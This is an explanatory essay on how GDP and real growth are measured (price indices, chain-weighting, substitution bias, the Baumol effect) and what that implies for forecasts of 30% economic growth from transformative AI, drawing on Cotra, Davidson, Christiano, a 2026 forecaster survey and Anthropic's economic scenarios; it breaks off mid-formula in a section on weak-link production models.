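# GDP growth as a yardstick for forecasting transformative automation

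## What GDP and its growth rate measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Policymakers use it to identify recessions and compare countries, financial markets use it to gauge economic prospects, and newspapers report its growth rate as a rough measure of how an economy is doing. Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also use GDP growth, to describe what might happen to an economy once machines can do most or all of the work that people now do. A common bold forecast is that output will grow by 30% a year instead of about 3%. The meaning of such a forecast depends on the rules statisticians use to calculate GDP.

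### What goes into the total

A final good is one that has reached its last user, while an intermediate good is one that another producer uses up in making something else. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells bread to shoppers for $5. The three sales add up to $8, but GDP counts only the $5 paid for the bread, because that price already includes the cost of the flour, which includes the cost of the wheat.

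Adding up each producer's value added also gives $5. Value added is the value of a producer's output minus the value of the intermediate goods it used up. Here that's $1 for the farmer (assuming the farmer bought nothing), $1 for the miller and $3 for the baker. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American figures, gives both definitions in its glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)*. Adding up incomes should give the same total, because the $5 ends up as somebody's wages, profits or other income.

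The agency uses all three, partly because the data arrive at different times. As the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) explained in a note on its methods, only the spending data are ready for the first estimate, about thirty days after a quarter ends. Income data typically follow with the second estimate, and value added by industry with the third. The spending version is the textbook formula

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

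where C is what people buy, I is business investment, G is what the government buys, X is exports and M is imports.

Two of these letters need explanation, starting with I, which stands for investment. The baker's oven is used to make bread, just as the flour is, but because it lasts for years, statisticians treat it as a final good and count it as investment. GDP is "gross" because they don't deduct the wear on existing ovens. The United Nations' *Introduction*, the draft opening chapter of the 2025 edition of the international rulebook for these statistics, also describes a net version, which subtracts depreciation and the depletion of natural resources. A machine therefore adds to GDP in the year it is built, even if it is used only to build more machines.

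GDP subtracts imports (M) because the spending terms in the formula already include them, so the minus sign does not mean that imports shrink the economy. If the wheat in the bread example came from abroad, shoppers would still spend $5, imports would be $1, and GDP would be $4, which is the value that the miller and the baker added. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has to use this method because its raw data, such as retail sales, do not separate domestic goods from imported ones. When a company fills a warehouse with foreign goods, the purchase counts as a contribution to growth under inventory investment, but an equal and opposite entry under imports leaves GDP unchanged.

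GDP per person is GDP divided by population. If GDP rises by 3% and population by 1%, GDP per person rises by about 2%. Gross world product (GWP), which many AI forecasts refer to, is the sum of all countries' GDP. To calculate it, economists convert each country's GDP to a common currency at either market exchange rates or purchasing-power rates. Purchasing-power rates adjust for price differences between countries, which gives poorer countries more weight.

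### Taking out the price changes

GDP as described so far is nominal, meaning that it values output at the prices people paid at the time. Nominal GDP can double because a country makes twice as much or because every price has doubled, and only the first counts as growth for this report. Real GDP uses a price index called the deflator to remove price changes, so its growth reflects changes in quantities.

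Real output is easy to measure when there is only one good. If a bakery sells 100 loaves at $5 one year and 103 loaves at $5.25 the next, its revenue rises from $500 to $540.75, and nominal output grows by about 8%. The price has risen by 5%, so dividing $540.75 by 1.05 gives real output of $515 in the first year's prices. That is 3% growth, which matches the increase in the number of loaves.

A real economy has no common unit like the loaf. The prices of haircuts, steel and software move differently, so statisticians have to decide how much weight to give each one in the average. They usually weight each product by its share of total spending, and many statistical offices now update those shares every period and multiply the period-by-period results together (chain-weighting). The index also depends on which prices it covers. According to an archived *Glossary "G"* from the Bureau of Economic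 Analysis, the American GDP price index covers what the United States produces, so it includes export prices but not import prices.

The first official American estimates of national income, directed by the economist Simon Kuznets, had to be adjusted for price changes to show how much real income had fallen. National income is a close precursor of GDP but, unlike GDP, deducts the wear on equipment. *National Income, 1929-1932* (Kuznets, 1934) put the income that the country produced at $83.0 billion in 1929 and $39.4 billion in 1932, a fall of 53%. Part of that fall reflected lower prices, since wholesale prices in 1932 were 68% of their 1929 level. Dividing the remaining 47.5% of nominal income by 68% gives about 70%, so real income fell by about 30%.

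Kuznets doubted this estimate because he suspected that wholesale prices had fallen further than prices in general. If so, dividing by wholesale prices made the real fall look too small, so he gave a range of 30 to 40%. For the income that individuals actually received, he used a cost-of-living index instead, which turned a 40% fall in dollars into a fall of perhaps 25% in purchasing power. That index covered only urban wage earners, and its weights came from a fifteen-year-old survey. No authoritative index covered both goods and services at both wholesale and retail prices. Even the first estimates of the Great Depression's depth therefore depended on the choice of price index.

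### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which real GDP rises over a period, normally a year. Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a total that already includes the earlier increases. If output grows at an annual rate *g* (0.03 for 3%), then after *t* years it is (1 + *g*)^*t* times as large, and it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

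| Growth rate | Output after 1 year (start = 1) | Output after 10 years | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.03 | 1.34 | about 23 | about 78 |
| 30% | 1.30 | 13.8 | about 2.6 | about 8.8 |

(There is a popular shortcut, which is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. It works well at 3% and gets worse as growth speeds up; at 30% it gives 2.3 years, which is too short.)

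A tenfold increase in an economy's growth rate is different from a tenfold increase in its output. If growth rises from 3% to 30%, after one year the economy is about 26% larger than it would otherwise have been. That is an enormous boom, but far less than a tenfold increase in output. The two are easy to confuse because they nearly coincide after ten years. Over a decade, output multiplies by about 13.8 at 30% growth and by about 1.34 at 3%, so the economy ends up about ten times as large as it would have been at 3%. The ratio is only about 3.2 after five years, and it is over 100 after twenty. A forecast that gives a growth rate should therefore also state how long that rate lasts.

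### What GDP was for

The work that Kuznets directed began in 1932, when Senator Robert La Follette used a Senate resolution to have the Commerce Department report on the national income of 1929 to 1931. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) gives two motives. A lack of data had made economic planning difficult in the First World War, and La Follette, who saw federal spending as a way out of the Depression, needed to know more about the economy to direct the money. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) reached the Senate in January 1934, with more than 200 tables showing which industries had shrunk and whose incomes had fallen. The report was meant to help the government manage a slump, and GDP still works well for that purpose.

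Kuznets foresaw that people would read more into national income than it measured. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, an essay on the statistic's origins, quotes his complaint in the 1934 report about readers who took a 30% fall in national income to mean that the nation's productivity and welfare had also fallen by 30%, or who assumed that a country with twice the income was twice "as well off". He wrote that such statements could be true only when "qualified by a host of 'ifs'". He also listed what he had left out, including the unpaid work that family members do for each other and illegal trades such as bootlegging. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) quotes the best-known version of his warning, that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income."

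The United Nations' draft chapter *National accounts and measures of wellbeing and sustainability* repeats the routine advice of the people who compile these accounts, that GDP "cannot and should not be considered a direct measure of well-being". Users still treat it as one. Jorgenson (2017), in *Production and Welfare*, plausibly attributes this misuse to the lack of any welfare measure in the national accounts, which led people to use GDP instead. The accounts do contain better candidates, and the draft chapter points to household income, consumption and net worth, preferably split by type of household.

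Despite these limits, GDP gives some indication of how people are faring. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, which exists to promote other indicators, grants that growing output has let governments pay for health systems and schools, and has contributed indirectly to longer lives and lower infant mortality. But GDP can also grow without people's lives improving.

GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a good and what they did pay. Someone who would have paid $30 for a book and gets it for $20 has a consumer surplus of $10, and GDP records the $20. If the price drops to $5, the buyer's surplus rises to $25, but the sale adds only $5 to nominal GDP. Real GDP corrects for the lower price and counts the book the same as before, but it still doesn't include the $25 surplus.

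### Three questions to keep apart

A forecast of 30% growth can mean that the published statistic will jump, that productive capacity (the quantity of things the economy can make) will jump, or that people will be much better off. These sound like the same claim because in ordinary times the three tend to move together.

GDP measures output, which can fall sharply while the capacity to produce remains largely intact. During the Depression, real income produced fell by about a third between 1929 and 1932 because people had stopped using much of the capacity, although most of the farms, mines and factories of 1929 were still there. With AI, the more common worry is that capacity could grow rapidly while the published figures lag. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect conventional statistics to reveal a transformation only after long delays, because surveys, classifications and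 even concepts need updating first. They compare it to the arrival of steam power. If statisticians of the time had kept tables of what each industry bought and sold, the tables would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the factory system that connected them.

A jump in capacity does not necessarily make people better off. GDP counts new machines as investment, so an economy could in principle grow by 30% a year for quite a while by building machines that build machines, while households consume no more than before. Even when total consumption rises, many people may not share in the gains. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP notes that the Industrial Revolution eventually raised average incomes, but that living standards stagnated for many people for decades. The group thinks AI could bring much faster productivity growth and mass unemployment at the same time,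 and calls it "myopic" to judge AI's merit to society by its contribution to GDP alone.

People can also benefit a good deal from a product that adds little to GDP. Coyle and Poquiz put the number of paying subscribers to the standard version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, at about 15.5 million in May 2025, compared with an estimated 400 million weekly users. The other users paid nothing, so any value they got from it was consumer surplus, which has no entry of its own under household consumption.

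## Defining a large acceleration by a growth rate

A forecaster can predict that AI will become able to make the world economy grow ten times faster without predicting that published figures will ever show it. The best-known definition based on this potential comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). To forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", she defined it as software that would cause a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth if people used it wherever it was profitable.

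Because of the "if", software can meet the definition without changing actual growth. Suppose a company finishes such a system, but governments ban it the next day or firms take thirty years to reorganise around it, and world growth stays at about 3%. The software still qualifies. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2050 in Cotra's sense is therefore making a claim about what software will be able to do, not about GWP in 2050. The definition still depends on GWP, though, because a forecaster deciding whether a system qualifies has to estimate how fast GWP would grow in a world that used the system fully. That hypothetical series needs price indices and weights just as the real one does.

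### From a capability to an outcome

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson left out the condition. He paraphrased her transformative AI as AI that drives GWP to grow at about 20 to 30% a year, and he asked how likely "explosive growth", meaning GWP growth above 30% a year, was by 2100. This is a claim about what will happen, so it comes true only if people build the machines and put them to work, and the resulting output is counted in GWP.

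The missing condition affects one step of Davidson's argument. He was checking whether economics gave good reason to reject Cotra's estimates, which were roughly 50% for transformative AI by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100, he reasoned, would rule out explosive growth and so rule out transformative AI this century. With Cotra's condition restored, the second half of that doesn't follow, because the world could have the software and not use it. (His conclusion survives, since he found no such strong grounds.)

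Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give the most careful wording in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They start from growth an order of magnitude above what is typical in today's frontier economies, the richest and most technologically advanced ones. They make this exact by requiring real GWP in some year to exceed 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Comparing GWP with its earlier peak excludes growth that only restores lost output. If a disaster cuts GWP from 100 to 70 and it climbs back to 95 the next year, that 36% growth would pass a plain 30% test, but GWP would have to exceed 130 to meet their definition.

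They also define output as what statistical agencies publish, provided the agencies work under conditions at least as good as those in frontier economies now, which includes adding new kinds of product to the figures. Anyone who adopts this definition is therefore forecasting the published statistic and assuming that statisticians keep up with the economy, which is a substantial assumption at 30% growth. If the agencies fell behind, it isn't obvious whether the forecast would be false or just impossible to check.

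"An order of magnitude" is also looser than "above 30%". Ten times 2% is 20%, and going from 20% to 30% growth can require much more automation. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call 30% the strict bar and report results from GATE, a simulation by the research group Epoch AI. With its default settings, growth may pass 20% once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks, but growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50 to 70% of them. This difference in automation is more useful than the simulation's dates, which are far too early (it projects 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely).

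### Doubling times and the order of events

The period in which advanced AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one is usually called "takeoff." According to the research project AI Impacts, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

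An economy that doubles in one year grows 100% that year. Doubling in two years requires growth of about 41% a year, in four years about 19%, and in eight years about 9%. "Slow" is relative here, since 19% a year is well above the peak of roughly 12% that Potlogea and Ho give for East Asian economies in the twentieth century. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom used "slow" only for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

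Read literally, the definition requires two events in a fixed order. A person who expects growth to rise to 20% and stay there has not predicted a slow takeoff in this sense, because output never doubles within a single year. AI progress that feels gradual to the people working on it can also fail to meet the definition, because the test is the order of the two events.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* worked out a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 1, while AI output triples every year. As AI output goes from 1/81 to 1/27, 1/9, 1/3, 1 and then 3, total output goes from 1.01 to 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2 and then 4. Total output doubles in the last year, from 2 to 4. It very nearly doubled over the four years before that, and ordinary growth in human output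 would take it past double, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

If AI output rises tenfold each year instead, the total first doubles in a single year when AI output jumps from 0.125 to 1.25, taking the total from 1.125 to 2.25. In the four years before that, AI had added only about 12% to the economy, so the takeoff is fast. In this model, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is AI output tripling each year. Christiano's test therefore depends largely on how fast AI output grows while it is still a small part of the total.

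### Why forecasters chose output

Part of the appeal is historical. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu explained the factor of ten by comparing it to the Industrial Revolution, which raised output growth to about ten times its rate in the farming era, or slightly more. The series Davidson used suggests the same scale, with GWP growth first passing 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, which makes 30% the next tenfold step. Defining the acceleration as tenfold therefore describes a change as big as the Industrial Revolution without specifying which jobs AI will do or what it will invent.

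Using output as the yardstick also lets AI forecasters draw on economists' models of growth and the long data series available to test them. No comparable theory exists for, say, the number of occupations that a machine can perform. Davidson needed such models because Open Philanthropy wanted an outside check on Cotra's dates to set priorities among its causes. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and found that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate.

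Christiano instead chose output because he thought of it as an indicator of other large effects of AI, including military advantage. This is the weakest of the reasons because it depends on output changing at about the same time as those effects, which critics doubt.

### Total output and output per person

"Ten times today's growth" gives a different threshold depending on whose growth it multiplies.

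| Growth rate today | Ten times that | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| World output, about 3% | 30% | 2.6 |
| US output, about 2.4% (2021–2025) | 24% | 3.2 |
| Frontier output per person, about 2% | 20% | 3.8 |

World output grows faster than output per person in the richest countries because world population is rising and poorer countries are catching up. Someone who takes 2% as normal, the rate at which output per person has grown in frontier countries since 1900, will call 20% growth a tenfold acceleration. Davidson's 30% threshold is stricter. If population grew by 1%, meeting it would require output per person to rise by nearly 29% (1.30 divided by 1.01), more than fourteen times the frontier rate.

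Davidson gives two reasons for using total GWP. He was assessing forecasts of GWP, and that series most strongly supports explosive growth. The second reason calls for some care because it means choosing the series that most favours the hypothesis. He acknowledges this and adds that output per person also accelerated over the long run.

The choice between total and per-capita GDP matters less once growth is fast. If GDP grows 3% a year and population grows 1%, about a third of the growth comes from having more people. If GDP grows 30% a year with the same population growth, that share falls to about a thirtieth. The ambiguity is therefore mostly in the baseline rate that forecasters multiply by ten.

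Automation also changes how growth in total output relates to growth in output per person. In Davidson's account, before about 1880, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas and more output. The extra workers raised both output and the population it is divided by. With AI, the extra workers are machines, which add to output but not to population, so nearly all the growth in output becomes growth in output per person.

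One of Erdil and Besiroglu's models shows how far this can go. They write output as

*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^(1−α)

where *A* is technology, *K* is capital and *L* is the number of workers, human and digital together. Investment can buy more digital workers in the same way that it buys more buildings. If *A* never improves, the economy can still settle into steady growth above 30% a year, provided digital workers are cheap enough and people save enough. On that path *Y*, *K* and *L* all grow at the same rate, so output per worker does not rise at all. Output per human rises at nearly the full 30%. An economist who counts digital workers as labour would see a fast-growing workforce with stagnant productivity, and one who counts them as capital would see the greatest productivity boom in history. Both would be looking at the same factories.

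### What forecasters expected in 2026

Respondents to the largest survey on these questions forecast growth far below 30%. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 "superforecasters" with records of exceptional accuracy, and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The team paid experts $100 an hour, but only about 3% of those invited finished the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those who didn't, though reweighting the answers to correct for this changed the results little.

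Respondents forecast the average annual growth of real US GDP over two five-year periods. They first gave their overall forecast, then their forecasts if AI progress was slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, by the end of 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

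| Median forecast of annual US growth | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

US growth averaged about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973. So the median economist, told to assume that machines outperform people at most work, expects slightly slower growth than during the postwar boom. Karger and colleagues conclude that no group forecasts anything close to a tenfold rise to 30%.

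The survey is weaker evidence against explosive growth than its medians suggest. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do at the end of 2030, but the first forecast period ends at the beginning of 2030, so most of it passes before the machines in the scenario exist. The second period starts fifteen years later. No question covered growth from 2030 to 2044, when the new machines would presumably cause a burst, and the team filled the gap by drawing a straight line between the two forecasts. An economist who expected growth of 20% for a decade and then a return to normal could have given answers close to the ones in the table. Probably few expected this, given the reasons they wrote down, but the forecasts don't rule it out.

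The survey also provides little information about unlikely outcomes. Under rapid progress, the median AI expert put a 10% chance on growth above 9.3% in 2045–2049. Some experts forecast growth well above 10%, but the team capped its combined distributions there to stop extreme answers from dominating. Those distributions therefore can't show how much probability anyone gave to 30% growth.

The scenarios also describe only AI's capabilities, not its use, and the instructions reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or difficulties of integration could delay deployment. Delay was the reason economists gave most often for expecting modest growth, and they pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity. A respondent could consistently believe that software meeting Cotra's definition will exist in 2030 and still forecast 3.3% growth,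 because her definition assumes away the delay that the respondent expects. This fits the team's finding that economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, took another route. Their paper, which the AI company Anthropic's research institute published in September, sets out three scenarios for the United States and attaches no probabilities to them. GDP growth in the twelve months to the start of 2030 is 2.4% under "modest" change, 5.4% under "substantial" change and 15.4% under "extreme" change, against 2% without AI. (These are logarithmic rates. As an ordinary percentage, the last is about 16.6%.)

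The differences come mainly from how much work AI does and how much it helps. To a first approximation, AI raises the economy's efficiency by

labour's share of income × share of tasks within AI's reach × how widely people use it on them × gain per use

which in the substantial scenario is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP ends up 8.3% above its path without AI, and most of the rest comes from extra capital, since firms build more machines to do the newly automated work. In the extreme scenario AI performs 30% of the economy's tasks and more than doubles productivity on them, and GDP is 32% above its path without AI. That figure is sensitive to how readily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues get anything from 21 to 43% by varying that one assumption.

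Even the extreme scenario falls short of a tenfold acceleration, whether growth is measured in total output or in output per member of the labour force. Total output grows by 15.4%, which is 7.7 times the 2% baseline. That baseline combines 0.33% growth in the labour force with 1.67% growth in output per member, and growth in output per member accelerates about ninefold. Workers as a group get almost none of the gain, since total labour income in 2030 is only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI.

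The 15.4% figure is not an upper limit on what AI could do, because the model stops in 2030 and leaves out rapid advances in robotics. It is also not a forecast. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive version, says the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI that businesses adopt quickly. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

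The substantial scenario's 5.4% is far above anything the survey's respondents expected for the 2020s, mostly because Anthropic's figure is for a single year at the end of a steep rise, while the survey's figures are five-year averages. Over the survey's 2025–2029 period, the three scenarios average roughly 2.3%, 3.7% and 8% a year. The 3.7% figure matches what AI experts and superforecasters expect under rapid progress.

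GDP also means different things in the two works. The survey asked respondents to forecast real GDP as the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes it, and described it only as output adjusted for inflation. The question didn't mention new goods or improvements in quality, so respondents were in effect forecasting whatever the Bureau's methods will record, including any changes to those methods before 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with academic co-authors, some respondents with the highest growth forecasts argued that US GDP might stop being a relevant indicator, and some asked whether an economy that expanded into outer space would count.

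In Korinek and colleagues' model, GDP combines the output of all tasks, with weights based on 2024 spending, and AI adds to it mainly by making tasks cheaper to perform. New tasks for workers appear in two of the scenarios, but they replace automated ones and add no new variety to what the economy produces. The model does not separately account for better products, and it assigns no value to what households do with AI for themselves.

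## How price weights and slow-growing sectors set the growth rate

Korinek and colleagues weight the tasks in their model by 2024 spending, a reasonable choice for a forecast that ends in 2030. Over longer periods, or with faster change, the choice of weights can make the difference between 8% growth and 48%. That is because real growth is a weighted average of the growth in quantities of individual goods:

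*g* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ

Here *g*₁ is the growth in the quantity of the first good, *w*₁ is that good's share of total spending, and so on. For example, if a good accounts for 20% of spending and its quantity rises by 1%, the total rises by 0.2% (Trammell 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*).

The formula is exact only over very short periods, when spending shares barely change. Over a decade the shares can change a lot, and statisticians have to choose which year's prices to use.

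### One decade, several growth rates

A Laspeyres index values both years' quantities at the earlier year's prices, and a Paasche index values them at the later year's prices. A Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). Statistical offices that chain their figures apply one of these formulas to each short period in turn.

Suppose an economy produces only computing and care.

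| | Computing | Care | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 units at $1 | 50 units at $1 | $100 |
| Ten years later | 5,000 units at $0.01 | 60 units at $1 | $110 |

At the old prices, the later output is worth $5,060. At the new prices, the earlier output is worth only $50.50, because its 50 units of computing come to 50 cents.

| Index | Calculation | Output multiplies by | Growth per year |
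|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (old prices) | 5,060 / 100 | 50.6 | 48% |
| Paasche (new prices) | 110 / 50.5 | 2.2 | 8% |
| Fisher | √(50.6 × 2.18) | 10.5 | 27% |
| Fisher, chained yearly | ten yearly results multiplied | 9.9 | 26% |

Every row covers the same goods and the same decade, and all the measurements are correct. A forecast of 30% growth would be correct at the old prices but wrong by the other three measures.

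The last row is based on prices and quantities changing at a steady rate. In that case, chaining also brings the extremes much closer together, with a chained Laspeyres index giving about 29% a year and a chained Paasche index about 23%. The price of computing falls by 37% each year, compared with 99% over the decade, so the old and new prices in each yearly comparison are much closer. If the whole change happened within a single year, yearly chaining would not narrow the gap, and output would grow either 2.2-fold or 50.6-fold that year, depending on whether new or old prices were used.

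### Why the United States began chaining in 1996

Until 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated what this method would have shown for 1998. Real GDP growth would have been 4.5% at 1995 prices, 6.5% at 1990 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices, the last of which is above the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

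Products that become relatively cheaper usually grow fastest in quantity, and using an old base year overstates growth because it values them at their former high prices. Economists call this substitution bias. It became severe after the mid-1980s, when the Bureau began adjusting computer prices for quality and found enormous declines. The Bureau moved the base year forward every five years, which lowered measured growth for recent years and made the figures for earlier years less accurate. Replacing 1990 prices with 1995 prices would have cut measured growth for 1998 by two percentage points.

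Whelan also doubts that the old figures were meaningful. They valued the computers Americans bought in 1998 at 1992 prices, which were much higher, but Americans would not have bought so many at those prices.

The Bureau now chains a Fisher index, a formula Canada adopted in 2001, so the choice of base year no longer affects growth. But the parts of real GDP no longer add up to the total, which can mislead anyone trying to isolate the effect of one technology. From 1996 to 1998, US real GDP grew 3.8% a year. Subtracting real computer output from real GDP leaves a remainder that grew 2.1% a year, so computers appear to have contributed 1.7 percentage points. Whelan's correct calculation has the remainder growing 3.2%, so computers contributed 0.6 points. Computer output was growing 60% a year, but by the share formula computers made up only about 1% of spending.

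Shares of real output are just as misleading, because they depend on which year's prices are used. In 1998, information-processing equipment made up 48% of American equipment investment at 1992 prices and 85% at 1960 prices, but only 34% of the dollars actually spent. The share of actual spending is the better measure of how much of an economy's resources go to AI.

### Wentworth's argument about smooth growth

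US real GDP is about six times what it was in 1960. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thought this was far too low. He listed things within reach of his desk, including a laptop, an internet connection and a phone with road maps of most of the world. In 1960, any one of them would have cost at least a hundred times the average annual income, if it could be bought at all. He reasoned that output measured at 1960 prices should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

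His explanation was the weights. At recent prices a transistor is worth next to nothing, so real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionised, such as housing. He drew a conclusion for AI from this. Forecasters sometimes point out that GDP grew smoothly through several technological upheavals and infer that AI's effects will arrive smoothly too. Wentworth considers that inference nearly worthless. Even after a sudden jump in AI, statisticians would compute real GDP at the prices that followed the jump, and something would still be expensive enough to dominate the total. (His example of a good that stays scarce, paintings by the old masters, is an odd one, since GDP counts only new production.)

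The argument fits fixed recent prices better than the chained index the United States uses. In the computing example, recent prices give growth of 8% a year and chaining gives 26%, so the boom would be obvious in the chained figures. Wentworth knew about chaining and, after some experimenting, thought his conclusion still roughly held over long periods. One fast-growing sector would produce a few years of good growth before its price fell far enough to shrink its weight. But the weight shrinks only if purchases rise too little to offset the fall in price.

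A commenter replied that the weights are correct for small changes. Suppose a person's well-being *U* depends on the quantities *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on that she consumes. A small change in those quantities changes her well-being by

d*U* = *U*₁ d*x*₁ + *U*₂ d*x*₂ + …

where *U*₁ is the value to her of one more unit of the first good. If she spends her money sensibly, she buys each good up to the point where these marginal values are proportional to prices. Dividing the equation by the value to her of one more dollar therefore gives

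*p*₁ d*x*₁ + *p*₂ d*x*₂ + …

which is the change in real GDP. On this view a transistor counts for little because one more transistor is worth little to anybody. Another commenter imagined a medical device that everyone needs to stay alive and that costs $100 a year, until somebody invents a one-cent pill that does the same job. Treatment is now 10,000 times cheaper, and each person is $99.99 a year better off.

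The first commenter also gave a counterexample to the idea that GDP tracks the least revolutionised goods. If people always spend the same fraction of their budget on each good, a revolutionised good keeps its full weight however cheap it becomes. Wentworth replied with the narrower claim that when a good's price falls by more than its quantity rises, the GDP curve looks almost the same with or without the revolution, so nobody can tell from the curve whether one happened.

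The narrower claim is sound as a warning against inferring the pace of technology from a smooth GDP curve. The commenter was defending a different claim, that prices measure what people gain from a little more of each good. That claim doesn't hold for large changes. A businessman in 1960 might have given a hundred houses for one smartphone, but the country could not have paid that price for a million of them. Adding up many small changes doesn't fully solve the problem, because the sum can depend on the order in which they happen.

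Measuring growth at old prices would make the problem worse. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At the old price of juice, this would count as the greatest boom in history, but in practice it would only give people at the beach free juice.

### The Baumol effect

Spending shares limit how much a single booming sector can add to total growth. Suppose 5% of spending goes to goods whose quantity doubles every year, while the quantity of everything else grows 1%. Total growth is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 6%. This simple formula uses shares from the start of the year and is inaccurate for a change as large as a doubling. If the share is still 5% at the end of the year, a Fisher index puts total growth a little under 5%. For total growth to reach 30% under the simple formula, the goods that double every year would have to make up about 29% of spending.

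Spending shares also change, usually in a way that slows growth. The economist William Baumol described how sectors with slow productivity growth become more expensive relative to everything else, take a rising share of spending and so hold down total growth. The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the relative quantities people buy when relative prices change by 1%. Spending shares stay constant if the elasticity is one, but if it is below one, a sector's share shrinks as its relative price falls.

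A fast-growing sector can lose its share of spending quickly. Suppose two sectors start with equal spending, the elasticity is one half, and the second sector's output never changes. Each year the first sector's relative price halves and people buy 41% more of its product, so its relative revenue falls by 29%. After ten years its share of spending is down from 50% to 3%. Its contribution to growth is down from about 21 percentage points a year to about 1, even though its output is still growing by 41% a year. In the earlier example, computing kept its share only because its quantity rose a hundredfold when its price fell a hundredfold.

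Agriculture fell from about half of GDP to a couple of percent as farming became more productive and corn became far cheaper. In 2018, an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one combine, according to Benjamin Jones's *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* Computing may be following the same path. The number of transistors on a chip has grown 50 million-fold since the 1970s, but computers' share of income in the US private business sector has fallen to 3.0%, after rising from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026).

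Jones considers 30% growth very unlikely, partly for this reason. Davidson, whose forecast he was reviewing, replied that a sector can add an enormous amount to output before its share shrinks. World output per person is about $10,000 a year, while some people consume more than $1 million. Bringing everyone up to that level would multiply output by 100, which would take eighteen years at nearly 30% growth. AI could begin with expert services that are now in short supply, such as medicine, law and teaching.

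Davidson is right that the Baumol effect takes time to slow growth. His hundredfold figure is less convincing, because part of what rich people buy, such as beachfront land, is scarce by nature, however many houses machines can build.

### Weak links in production

Food and computing lost weight in GDP because of how people chose to spend their money. A slow task inside a production process can hold back output more directly.

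Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built an influential model of this problem, in which AI is the latest stage in a long history of automation. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, an economy can automate nearly every task and still grow at a limited rate, because the remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a later paper by Charles Jones (2026), gives the example that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

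Jones and Tonetti try to measure how tightly such "weak links" bind. In the simplest version of their model, output *Y* combines the quantities *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on of many tasks:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ below one, every task is essential. If all the tasks but one become infinitely plentiful, total output equals the quantity of the remaining one. And if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, output rises only by a factor of

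(1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

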